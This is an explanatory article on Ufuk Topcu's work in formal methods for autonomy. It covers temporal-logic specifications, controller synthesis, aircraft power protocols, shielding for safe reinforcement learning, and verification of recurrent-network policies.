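# Ufuk Topcu on formal methods and shielding for safe reinforcement learning

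## Who is Ufuk Topcu, and what is a formal guarantee?

Ufuk Topcu is a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of Texas at Austin. He works mainly on ways to prove mathematically that autonomous systems, such as drones and self-driving cars, will behave as their designers require. According to his university profile, *Ufuk Topcu*, he earned his doctorate in mechanical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2008. He then did research at the California Institute of Technology and the University of Pennsylvania. He has been in Austin since 2015 and directs the Center for Autonomy there.

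Topcu came to autonomy from control theory, the mathematics of steering a physical system by feedback. In the Oden Institute's *Ufuk Topcu on the Future of Trustworthy Autonomy* (2026), he recalls that the subject's "abstract beauty" drew him in as an undergraduate. He later worked with drones, which he calls an "experimental playground", where he could try the abstract ideas on problems with real consequences.

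### Models, specifications and proofs

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does it. Computer scientists first used them on hardware and software. The reason to use them on vehicles is that some faults rarely show up in testing. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Topcu wrote with eight colleagues, describes a driverless car with three parts. A planner draws the path, a safety system brakes hard when the car strays from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller limits how fast the wheels can turn at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit makes the car run wide, so the safety system brakes. The lower speed tightens the steering limit further, and the car can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each part works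 as intended, and the trouble comes from an unlucky choice of parameters for the planned paths.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a road. Its situation, or state, consists of the robot's position (kerb, road, far side) and the nearest car's position (out of sight, approaching, on the crossing). A *policy* is a rule that tells the robot which action to take in each state. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model that lists the states and actions and gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′, given the current state s and the action a. For instance, if the robot waits beside an empty road, a car might come into sight with probability 0.2. *Reinforcement learning* finds a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward, such as ten points for a delivery and minus a thousand for a collision. The learner does not need to know the probabilities in advance, but it has to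 try dangerous crossings to learn that they are dangerous.

A reward makes collisions expensive. A *specification*, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, can forbid them. Topcu's group often writes specifications in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a language for statements about sequences of events. Here is an "always" formula for the robot:

□ ¬(robot_on_road ∧ car_on_crossing)

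Read aloud: "always, it is not the case that the robot is on the road while a car is on the crossing." And an "until" formula:

box_locked U at_door

The first formula, which forbids collisions, is a *safety specification*, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many steps, as a collision would in a recording. The second formula requires the parcel box to stay locked until the robot is at the customer's door. "Until" in LTL also requires the robot to reach the door eventually, so a robot that waits at the kerb forever violates the formula, but no finite recording can prove that it has.

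A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, but the algorithms described here need a finite number. An *abstraction* is a simplified finite model that allows for every behaviour of the real environment relevant to the specification. The nine combinations of robot and car positions are enough only if the model includes every relevant way the robot and car can move between them. For example, if wet leaves can make the robot slide off the kerb, the model has to include that slide.

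Suppose a car reaches the crossing one step after it comes into sight, another may follow right behind it, and the robot needs one step to get onto the road and one to get off. *Model checking* tests algorithmically whether a model meets a specification. Given the policy "always go", a model checker returns a counterexample in which a car is approaching, the robot leaves the kerb, and both are on the crossing. *Reactive synthesis* instead constructs a controller that meets the specification whatever the environment does within the model. For a safety specification, the algorithm starts from the collision and works backwards, marking every state from which the traffic can force a collision no matter what the robot does, until no more states can be marked. The controller may then take any action that cannot lead into a marked state. A robot meets the specification if it leaves the kerb only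 when no car is in sight and then keeps moving. The calculation does not use probabilities, so a car that turns up once a year counts as much as one that turns up every minute.

On a wider road, where the robot spends two steps and cannot reverse, a collision is certain once the robot is one step out and a car is approaching. The algorithm therefore marks that state too. Setting off when the road is empty can still lead to it, so only staying on the kerb is safe. If the specification also requires delivery, synthesis reports that no controller exists, which is useful to learn at the design stage. Real rules can conflict in the same way. The 2023 survey cites Singapore's driving handbooks, which tell drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked vehicle and also forbid them to cross a double white line. A driver passing a badly parked car in a narrow lane cannot obey both rules.

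A formal guarantee therefore has the form "if the model holds, the specification holds". As Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write, "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system." A cyclist faster than any car in the model can hit the robot even if the proof is correct. They regard getting the formal model to agree with the assumptions made earlier in the design as the most significant barrier to certifying such systems. Richer models help to a degree, and the survey moves from models without probabilities to MDPs and then to *partially observable* MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent cannot see the current state directly. Topcu's group has also used models of this kind to study privacy, unpredictability and deception, in work such as "Identity Concealment Games" (2021), listed in the csauthors.net bibliography *Ufuk Topcu*.

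### Which starting points are safe?

Around the time of his doctorate, Topcu sought the same kind of conditional proof for continuous motion, without using a finite abstraction. An autopilot returns an aircraft to steady flight after a small gust but may fail to do so after a large enough one. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system settles. Computing it exactly is hard in general, so Topcu, Packard and Seiler (2008), in *Local stability analysis using simulations and sum-of-squares programming*, looked for regions that provably lie inside it.

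The main tool is a Lyapunov function V. Like height in a bowl, V is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If the set of states where V(x) ≤ γ, for some number γ, is bounded and V decreases along every trajectory inside it, then a system that starts in the set stays there and approaches the resting point. Proving that V decreases means showing that a certain polynomial is never negative. One way is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y², and standard optimisation software can search for such a decomposition. Topcu and his co-authors used simulations to suggest candidates for V and sums of squares to certify them.

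States outside the certified region may also be safe, so the method is cautious, and the choice of V determines how cautious. In the column *Ask the Experts*, Andrew Packard, Topcu, Seiler and Balas (2010) showed that for a two-variable textbook system, a polynomial of degree six recovered almost the entire true region. They put the practical limit at roughly eight to ten state variables, with one or two inputs and dynamics of degree three, which is enough for a simplified aircraft but not for a car in traffic.

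### Planning one stretch at a time

At Caltech, Topcu moved to systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Reactive synthesis applies to these systems, but the computation it requires is the main obstacle. If the delivery robot's street has twenty crossings and the nearest car at each can be in one of three positions, the traffic alone has 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion, and the synthesised controller has to be right for all of them. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, 2012) gives conditions under which a controller can plan a short way ahead at a time, such as the next crossing or two, and still keep its guarantee.

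Their method accepts specifications in a restricted form called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity. Such a specification requires that if the environment always obeys certain rules and certain helpful events keep recurring, then the system always obeys its safety rules and reaches each of its goals again and again. In the robot's case, if every road is clear from time to time, then the robot never meets a car on a crossing and keeps getting to its customers.

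1. Build a finite abstraction of the physical system.
2. For each goal, sort the states into sets W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, ordered by closeness to the goal, with W₀ holding the states in which the robot has reached it. Each block of the street could be one set.
3. For every set Wⱼ other than W₀, choose a next target F(Wⱼ) that is strictly closer to the goal.
4. Find an *invariant* Φ, a condition that the robot must keep true throughout, so that no short plan ends in a place where the next one cannot start. If an alley leads to a gate that may be locked, Φ might say "never in the alley".
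5. For each set, synthesise a controller for a short problem: starting in Wⱼ with Φ true, obey the safety rules, keep Φ true and get to F(Wⱼ).

If the sets cover all the states, Φ holds at the start, and every short problem has a solution, then the short controllers together meet the original specification. Each one brings the system strictly closer to the goal, and there are only finitely many sets to pass through.

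*TuLiP* (Temporal Logic Planning; Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and colleagues, 2011) presented a Python toolbox that carries out these steps. It accepts physical systems with linear dynamics and bounded disturbances, and returns either a controller or a list of starting states from which the environment can make any controller fail. Some earlier tools could handle richer dynamics or more of LTL, but their controllers were correct only for an environment fixed and known beforehand.

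Much of the difficulty is in finding Φ. TuLiP starts with no restriction, tries all the short problems, excludes the starting states that fail, and tries again. In an autonomous driving application, there were too many states for this to work, so the user had to write Φ by hand using the toolbox's hints. TuLiP then checked that it was good enough.

### An aircraft's power supply

In TuLiP, the "environment" includes everything the controller cannot command, including hardware failures. This definition suits aircraft electrical systems, where generators feed power lines (buses) through heavy switches (contactors) and the control logic must reroute power when something breaks. Engineers usually write that logic by hand and verify it afterwards. In *Specification and Synthesis of Reactive Protocols for Aircraft Electric Power Distribution*, Xu, Topcu and Murray (2015) instead wrote the requirements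 in LTL and synthesised the logic from them.

Their case study has four generators, two rectifier units that turn alternating current into direct current, six buses and ten contactors. They assume that the environment always leaves at least one generator and at least one rectifier healthy, since no switching can power a bus when every generator has failed. Nearly all the requirements are "always" formulas. A contactor next to a failed generator or rectifier must get the command to open. Two alternating-current generators must never feed the same bus. The two essential buses may lose power for at most three time steps, and the direct-current buses must never lose it.

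TuLiP took 258 seconds to produce a controller with 2,049 states. In one simulated run, a generator and a rectifier failed at step 1 and a second generator failed at step 2. The contactor beside the second generator was slow and opened only at step 4, so one essential bus lost power for three steps, the maximum allowed, and regained it at step 5.

Xu and colleagues also split the system into a left and a right half, with a controller for each. Synthesis failed at first because the left controller could not keep its own buses powered if both its generators failed. They fixed this with a contract under which the right half always keeps one of its buses powered and closes the connecting switch when the left half signals that it has no healthy generator. The split saves computing time, but its guarantee covers fewer failures because it rests on a stronger assumption. The single controller needs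 at least one of the four generators and either rectifier to be working, while the pair needs at least one of the two right-hand generators and the right-hand rectifier.

For a simpler version, in which essential buses may never lose power, synthesis took about 5 seconds for each half and 10 for the whole. Adding one more row of components to the whole raised the time to 1,000 seconds. For unrestricted LTL, synthesis time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. GR(1) reduces this to a polynomial in the number of states, but every additional on-off variable doubles the number of states.

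The other weakness is the case study's model, which assumes perfect sensors and contactors that never break. To test such assumptions, Rogersten, Xu and colleagues, including Topcu, built a small version out of batteries, inverters and relays in *An Aircraft Electric Power Testbed for Validating Automatically Synthesized Reactive Control Protocols*. Aircraft buses may typically go without power for no more than 50 milliseconds, but the testbed's control loop needed between 283 and 333 milliseconds whenever it changed a relay, so the team had to adopt a looser limit. They also examined what happens when the assumptions about the environment are violated. If both rectifiers failed, the single controller entered a state for which synthesis had provided no next move, and everything stopped, including the alternating-current side, which was still in working order. With separate controllers for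 the two sides, the alternating-current side kept running.

Engineers can measure a relay and correct the model, but nobody can write down in advance how the pedestrians on a particular street will behave around a delivery robot. A model that allows for anything they might do could keep the robot from ever leaving the kerb. Reinforcement learning can work without the model, but by itself it provides no proof. From 2015, Topcu led a project that combined synthesis with learning-based models of how people drive, according to CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems. A shield combines synthesis and learning more directly. It is a synthesised system that replaces a learner's action only when that action could lead to a violation.

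## How does a shield keep a reinforcement learner safe?

The idea of a shield began in hardware. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed attaching a small synthesised component to a design too complex to verify. The component would correct any output that would break one of a few critical rules. The same year, in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu synthesised a strategy that allowed several correct moves at each step, and had a learner choose among them to maximise reward.

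In 2018, members of both teams worked together on *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, with Topcu as last author. The paper put a shield around a reinforcement learner. The 2015 learning method could not handle complicated problems because it did not work with function approximation, in which a neural network or another compact formula replaces a table with an entry for every state. A shield depends only on the learner's inputs and outputs, so the learner can be a neural network.

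### Building the shield

The running example in the 2018 paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner's job is to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. In LTL, with ○ for "at the next step", half of the valve rule is:

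□ ((open ∧ ○close) → (○○close ∧ ○○○close))

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it has to stay closed for two more seconds.

1. Translate the specification into a *safety automaton*, a finite machine that reads each action and observation and moves to an error state when they break a rule. The tank's automaton has six working states, which track the valve's setting and how recently it changed.
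2. Write the abstraction of the environment as a second automaton. For the tank, it divides the water level into 100 one-litre bands and gives the bands the level can move to in one second. The heater does not appear in it.
3. Combine the two automata into a game between the environment, which picks observations, and the system, which picks actions. Six times 100 gives 600 states. One more state stands for every violation and another for every departure from the abstraction, which makes 602.
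4. Work backwards from the error state, as for the road crossing, to mark the losing states. The unmarked states form the *winning region* W, which contains most of the 602.
5. During operation, keep track of the current game state. If the learner's action leads to a state in W, pass it on. Otherwise, substitute an action that does.

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the valve has been closed for a while, and the learner proposes to open it. Opening it breaks no rule immediately, but the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds. In that time, up to 6 litres could flow in with nothing flowing out, and the tank would overflow. The automaton accepts levels up to 99 litres, so the shield blocks the valve from opening above 93. When the tank is nearly empty, closing the valve could let 3 litres drain away before it may open again, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level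 reaches 4 litres.

The correctness proof is short. From every state in W, at least one action leads to another state in W. The shield can therefore always offer such an action, and the system never reaches the error state.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove *minimal interference*, which means the shield blocks an action only when it has to. For any blocked action, they construct an MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and that gives a positive probability to every sequence of events the abstraction allows. In that MDP, the blocked action can lead to a violation no matter what the learner does afterwards. The real environment might be that MDP, so no shield could allow the action and still guarantee safety. The interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction, though. If the engineers knew only that the valve lets in at most 5 litres a second, the shield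 would have to keep it closed above 84 litres instead of 93.

Both proofs assume that the environment stays within the abstraction. In the game, the system wins if the environment departs from the abstraction, since the system only has to work in environments that fit the model. If a broken pressure regulator let in 10 litres a second, the level would jump further than the abstraction allows, and the game would enter what the authors call a "paradise state", where the system has won for good. Every action would then count as safe, so the shield would pass whatever the learner proposed while the tank filled up. Engineers could use this event as an alarm, because it shows that the model is wrong, but the construction includes no fallback.

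### Learning with a shield in place

When the shield substitutes an action, the agent updates its policy with the reward that the substitute earned. For the action originally proposed, it can record either a penalty, which teaches that the action is bad without the agent having to try it, or the same reward as the substitute. With the second option, an agent that proposes "open" at 95 litres will find that "open" does as well as "closed", because the shield replaces "open" with "closed".

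The shield has to stay on after training in both cases. Penalties do not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions. With shared credit, an optimal policy may well include them, since the agent never had to learn to avoid them.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield selects the first safe one. This leaves more of the choice to the agent and speeds up learning, because one step can provide an update for every rejected action as well as the executed one. A longer preprint by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describes a variant in which the shield first gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from.

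Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy given enough experience, and they still converge when a shield is added. The environment and the shield together form another MDP, in which each state combines a state of the environment with a state of the shield, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. For this to hold, the agent must observe the shield's state (for example, how long the valve has been open), and the shield must pick substitute actions the same way throughout.

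This argument only preserves a guarantee that the algorithm already had, so it is little help with the many deep networks that lack one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) obtains convergence guarantees for deep reinforcement learning by shifting the policy's probabilities towards safer actions instead of rejecting actions outright. This method can also account for noisy sensor readings. However, unsafe actions may still be possible, even if they are less likely.

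### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In the first, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a grid in a fixed order without crashing. They used two grids, one of 9 by 9 cells and one of 15 by 9 cells with a second agent circling the middle. In the preprint, the small grid also has a rule against lingering on bombs. The robot used tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of long-term reward for every action in every state. Synthesizing the shield took about 2 seconds for the small grid and 0.6 seconds for the large one.

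Only the unshielded robots had negative rewards. One of them received a larger penalty for crashes, but it still never reached the top score. In the larger grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the optimal path. Robots that proposed one action at a time, or that could be penalized for corrections, settled on worse routes. Designers therefore have to choose how to reward a corrected action, even though safety does not depend on that choice.

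The second test was a simulated car that learned to drive clockwise around a block with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the same long-term rewards. The car's sensors detected walls less than 60 pixels away, and synthesizing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car improved but was still crashing when training ended after about 150 episodes. For the water tank, synthesis took less than a second, and two standard algorithms reached an optimal policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it. The last test was a Pacman-like game on an 18-by-5 grid with one ghost. Synthesis took less than 7 seconds, and the shielded player cleared the maze from the first episode on.

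These are small problems. The larger grid has 135 cells, and the abstraction was exact for both grids, so the results are little evidence of how well shields built from rough models work. The preprint also tests a shield on a harder game, Atari's *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation and left the score about the same. But it read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. A physical robot would need sensors good enough to supply comparable information.

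### Where does the model come from?

The main objection to shielding is that engineers must know what is dangerous before learning starts. Engineers with a good enough model to build a shield have already done much of the work that reinforcement learning was supposed to save them. Alshiekh and colleagues call this need for a model the "main downside" of their approach. They reply that it is unavoidable because, if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, no method can identify them without some information about that dependence. They add that the effort is worthwhile because shielded agents also learn faster.

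The reply is correct but incomplete. A model of the danger can be much smaller than a model of the task, as with the tank, where the abstraction leaves out the heater, but that does not make it easier to obtain outside a simulator, where nobody has written down the rules. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model of a small grid world with a single command. The user never has to write or read the model because the grid world's code already contains the rules.

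Later researchers have relaxed the assumptions of the 2018 paper one at a time, and each step has cost some of the original guarantee.

### Accepting some risk

The 2018 shield ignores probabilities. If a ghost could conceivably catch Pacman after every available move, no winning strategy exists and synthesis fails. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, a paper without Topcu, compared risks instead. For each action a, they computed val(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. The shield permits a if

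δ · val(a) ≤ the smallest such value among the available actions,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the minimum risk. If the safest action has a 1% risk, it can accept 2%, but if the safest action has a 40% risk, it can accept 80%. Some action is always available, which is the advantage of a relative threshold.

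There is no longer any fixed limit on the overall risk. Each val(a) assumes that the agent plays as safely as possible afterwards, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad but permitted choices can make a violation very likely. They also looked only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in their model, which they had learned by watching the ghosts, would build up over longer periods. They report these results for 300 training episodes of Pac-Man:

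| Maze | Ghosts | Wins, no shield | Wins, shield | Mean score, no shield | Mean score, shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pacman from being surrounded. The shield for the largest maze took about six hours to compute on a single processor core. This was feasible only because the shield can ignore which dots Pacman has eaten, which cuts one of the mazes from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². Others have since applied the technique to 31 Atari games, according to *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler et al., 2022).

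### Several agents

Two robots can collide even when each acts sensibly. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj, Topcu and colleagues first tried a central shield, which checks the agents' joint action and changes as few individual actions as possible. The computation needed to synthesize this shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the team could not build one for more than two agents on their grid maps.

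Their alternative, *factored* shielding, divides the map into blocks with one shield each. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow the move. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

Without a shield, one of the tested learning algorithms still caused occasional collisions after training on all four maps, but with either kind of shield it caused none. Heavier collision penalties were a poor substitute for a shield because they led agents on two maps to stop trying to reach their targets. In two further tasks with four agents each, unshielded learners collided about 207 and 14,419 times over 20,000 training episodes, while learners with factored shields never collided.

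However, waiting at borders can reduce reward. On one map, the average reward was 74 with the central shield and 38 with factored ones. The researchers also had to divide the maps by hand. The scheme needs a default action that is always safe, such as standing still, and an aircraft in flight has no such action. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) instead combines separate shields through assumptions and guarantees, like the contract between the two halves of the aircraft power system.

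### Limited sight

The original shield also works only if the current state of the game is known. If a parked van hides the road from the delivery robot, a car may be approaching even though the robot sees none. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), another paper with Topcu, presents a shield that tracks the set of all states that fit the history of actions and observations, here "out of sight" and "approaching". It permits an action only if the agent can still meet the specification from every set of states that could result. The robot may leave the kerb only if doing so would be safe in both cases.

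Whether a safe policy exists doesn't depend on the probabilities of the states in the set, so the shield only needs to know which transitions are possible. If the specification just lists states to avoid, the shield still works when the model includes transitions that never happen. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model needs exactly the right transitions, because a transition that doesn't exist could look like a way to get there. The agent will then eventually reach the goal if it keeps trying every permitted action, but there is no limit on how long that may take.

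Carr and colleagues also phased the shield out after training. Their agents continued to behave safely, which suggests that agents can learn safe behavior from a temporary shield. But no theorem guarantees safety once the shield is off, and the researchers suggest phasing it out in cases where a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

Tracking sets of states takes a lot of computation, because a model with only 20 states has more than a million possible sets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore splits the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a shield for each. It reports safe learning in environments a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle. The method works only on problems that divide naturally into parts, and it treats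 the borders between them cautiously.

### Learning the shield itself

The most direct response to the objection about models is to learn the shield from data. Tappler et al. learn both the structure of the environment and its probabilities, whereas earlier methods often took the structure as given. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) covers robots whose dynamics depend on unmeasured quantities. It estimates those quantities while the robot is moving, so the accuracy of the estimates limits how well the shield works.

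*ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment. It uses a *critic*, a function that estimates how much risk each action carries. Before the agent picks an action, the shield uses these estimates to adjust the policy's action probabilities so that the risk stays within a budget. The safety guarantee includes a term for the critic's error. That error goes to zero if the critic stores its values in a table and the agent explores enough. If the critic is instead fitted to n data points, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under suitable conditions. The guarantee is therefore weaker early in training, when a learner most needs a shield. An accurate critic also needs data about dangerous actions, which must come from a simulator, old records or the agent taking those actions.

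The same difficulty arises in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which keeps updating its shield as new data arrive. If the agent takes only permitted actions, it never finds out whether the shield was wrong to forbid the others, so the method has to address exploration beyond what the current shield allows.

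## What can be guaranteed when the model is unknown or the policy is a neural network?

An agent that learns in a simulator or on a closed test track can try actions that a shield would have to forbid on a street. It can gather data until its model is accurate enough, then compute a policy from that model. The agent has no protection while it learns, but the resulting policy can still have a guarantee.

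### Unknown probabilities

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, consider an agent that knows its states and actions but not the transition probabilities. For instance, a robot may have a map of an area but not know how often it will slip on the gravel there. The agent looks for the policy most likely to satisfy a given LTL specification.

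The agent estimates each probability by counting. If it has driven north from a cell 200 times and slid sideways 30 times, its estimate for sliding is 0.15. A state becomes "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough for the estimates to be precise. The algorithm merges all the other states into a single imaginary state that counts as success, and the agent follows whichever policy is best in this optimistic model over the next T steps. If that policy isn't already nearly as good as the best one, the model must have overrated it by counting unknown states as success. The agent then has a fair chance of reaching an unknown state within T steps and collecting new data there, so every state eventually becomes known.

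Fu and Topcu prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose chance of success is within 3ε of the best achievable. Here δ is the risk that the data were misleading, and ε is the imprecision that remains if they were not. An imprecise model can make the chosen policy look up to ε better than it is and the best policy look up to ε worse, which accounts for 2ε. The last ε comes from planning only T steps ahead, where T must be large enough that the best policy's chance of success within T steps is within ε of its chance over unlimited time.

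The number of learning steps grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. A complicated specification takes longer to plan for, but it needs more data only if it needs a longer T.

Polynomial growth can still mean a lot of data. In an example with eight states, the agent needed 274,968 steps to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. It had found the optimal policy by step 204,468, but did not yet have enough data to establish this. With a permitted error of 0.05, it needed 55,321 steps, and the actual error was 0.00445. A second test took 155,089 steps. In it, a simulated robot on a 10-by-10 grid with four kinds of terrain had to keep visiting three regions in order while avoiding unsafe cells.

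The guarantee applies only to the policy that the algorithm finally returns. Until then, the agent seeks out unknown states, some of which may be unsafe, and the algorithm sometimes restarts it somewhere else when it seems to be stuck. Even a policy close to the best possible may perform poorly. In the eight-state example, the best policy succeeds only 22% of the time from the first state.

A robot learning from a single trajectory cannot revisit each state hundreds of times, but physical knowledge can make up for some of the missing data. For example, if engineers know how sharply a vehicle's acceleration can vary with its speed, measuring the acceleration at one speed also gives bounds on it at nearby speeds.

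### Specifications that are hard to learn

Some LTL specifications cannot be learned reliably from any fixed amount of data. Suppose the delivery robot must stay parked forever and can choose between two brakes. One never slips, and the other slips once in ten thousand steps on average. The first satisfies "always parked" with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, since it will slip eventually. A thousand trials will probably not reveal the difference, and for any number of trials, some slip rate is too low to detect. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) uses an example of this kind to show that a near-optimal policy can be impossible to find in bounded time. The 2014 bound avoids the problem by assuming that the learned model contains exactly the transitions that are possible in reality, which would be false if a slip were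 too rare to appear in the data.

Numerical rewards are easier to learn from, but they can fail to express a simple task. Littman and Topcu's team describe an agent that should reach a goal without entering a bad state. One action passes through a bad state once and then reaches the goal. The other reaches the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, but otherwise leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever. Only the second action can succeed, so the agent should always choose it.

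Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r, and each later step counts for 0.8 times as much as the one before. The total penalty for being stuck forever is then r(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5r. If p = 0.1, the second action has an expected penalty of 0.5r, against r for the first, and any r above 0.16 produces the right choice. But if p = 0.3, the expected penalty of the second action is 1.5r, so raising r only makes the right action look worse, and no penalty produces the right choice.

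Their alternative, geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), keeps the operators of LTL but gives each of them a fixed probability of expiring at every step. "Always parked" then means "parked until the operator expires". If it expires with probability 0.1 per step, the good brake still succeeds with probability 1, and the other succeeds with probability about 0.999 instead of 0. A small error in the estimated slip rate now causes only a small error in the result. GLTL also handles the two-action example for every p below 1, because the specification adds a memory of whether the agent has already entered a bad state. This memory makes the model larger, and in one test a grid of 25 states grew to 98.

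GLTL gives up some of the original meaning in exchange. With an expiry probability of 0.1, "always" covers ten steps on average, which is a weak guarantee for a parked robot. Designers also have to choose an expiry probability that suits the task's length, so the specification still depends somewhat on the environment.

Sometimes nobody has written down the specification, and the agent has to infer it from its rewards. A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that divides a task into stages, such as collecting a parcel and then delivering it, so that the agent can learn a separate policy for each stage. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning the machine and the policies together to papers from 2019 and 2020. A learned machine may fit every episode so far and still lack a rule that no episode has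 tested. For example, if a delivery robot has never tried to open the parcel on the way, the machine will not contain the rule against opening it, and a proof based on the machine will not cover that rule.

### Recurrent neural networks

Verifying a neural policy is difficult even when the model and the specification are known. In a POMDP, the agent often has to remember what it saw earlier, such as a car that disappeared behind a parked van. Recurrent neural networks do this well by carrying a *hidden state*, a set of continuous numbers updated at each step. But the hidden state has far too many possible values to check one by one.

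In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) use a neural network to propose a policy and a model checker to verify it, because checking a policy is much easier than finding one. No algorithm can find a satisfying policy for every POMDP that has one, but a model checker can efficiently compute the probability that a given finite-memory policy succeeds.

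1. Pretend that the agent can see everything, and compute a policy that meets the specification. Run this policy and record what an agent with limited sight would have observed, along with the actions taken.
2. Train a recurrent network to predict the actions from the observations.
3. Insert a small extra network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers, each of which must be −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most 3ᴮ memory states. Run the network and record how it moves between them, which gives a *finite-state controller*, a policy with a finite memory.
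4. Combine the controller with the POMDP. No choices remain open, so the result is a Markov chain, and a model checker computes the exact probability that it meets the specification.
5. If the probability is too low, find the states responsible for the failure and look at how the controller chooses actions there. If the choices are close to random, the network has seen too few such situations, so generate more training data starting from those states and return to step 2. If the choices are definite but wrong, allow more memory and return to step 3.

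A small example shows why the last step distinguishes the two cases. An agent has to reach a target with probability 0.9 but cannot tell three "blue" states apart. A memoryless controller that always goes up succeeds a third of the time. Its choices are not random, so more data would not help. With two memory states, the controller can go up first and then down, which meets the specification.

The main test was a grid on which the agent had to reach a goal without hitting fixed obstacles or a randomly moving one. Carr and his co-authors compared their method with PRISM-POMDP, an established tool that searches for a policy directly:

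| Grid | States | PRISM-POMDP: success | Time | Extracted controller: success | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 333 | 0.84 | 74 s | 0.80 | 123 s |
| 4 × 4 | 1,088 | 0.93 | 1,035 s | 0.92 | 160 s |
| 5 × 5 | 2,725 | out of memory | – | 0.95 | 312 s |
| 10 × 10 | 49,060 | out of memory | – | 0.85 | 2,561 s |
| 20 × 20 | 798,040 | out of memory | – | 0.98 | 8,173 s |
| 30 × 30 | 4,045,840 | out of memory | – | 0.97 | 61,350 s |

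The training data for the two largest grids came from a smaller one. The method timed out on a 40-by-40 grid. Verification was fast on moderately sized grids. On the 5-by-5 grid, it took about 2 of the 312 seconds, while training the network took 206.

Extracting the memory from the network worked better than designing it by hand, as the group had done in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019). In the largest maze that both versions attempted, the average cost of reaching the goal fell from 100 to 23. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020), which introduced the automatic extraction, claims results within 2% of the optimum. But in one maze in its own data, the controller's cost was 13.29, about 10% higher than the 12.04 of a conventional solver.

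Pretending that the agent can see everything also leaves information-gathering actions out of the training data. In a benchmark called RockSample, a rover can check whether a rock is worth drilling. If the rover can already see which rocks are worth drilling, it never checks, so the training data contain no examples of checking. The 2019 method did worse than a conventional solver on RockSample, although it was much faster on the largest version.

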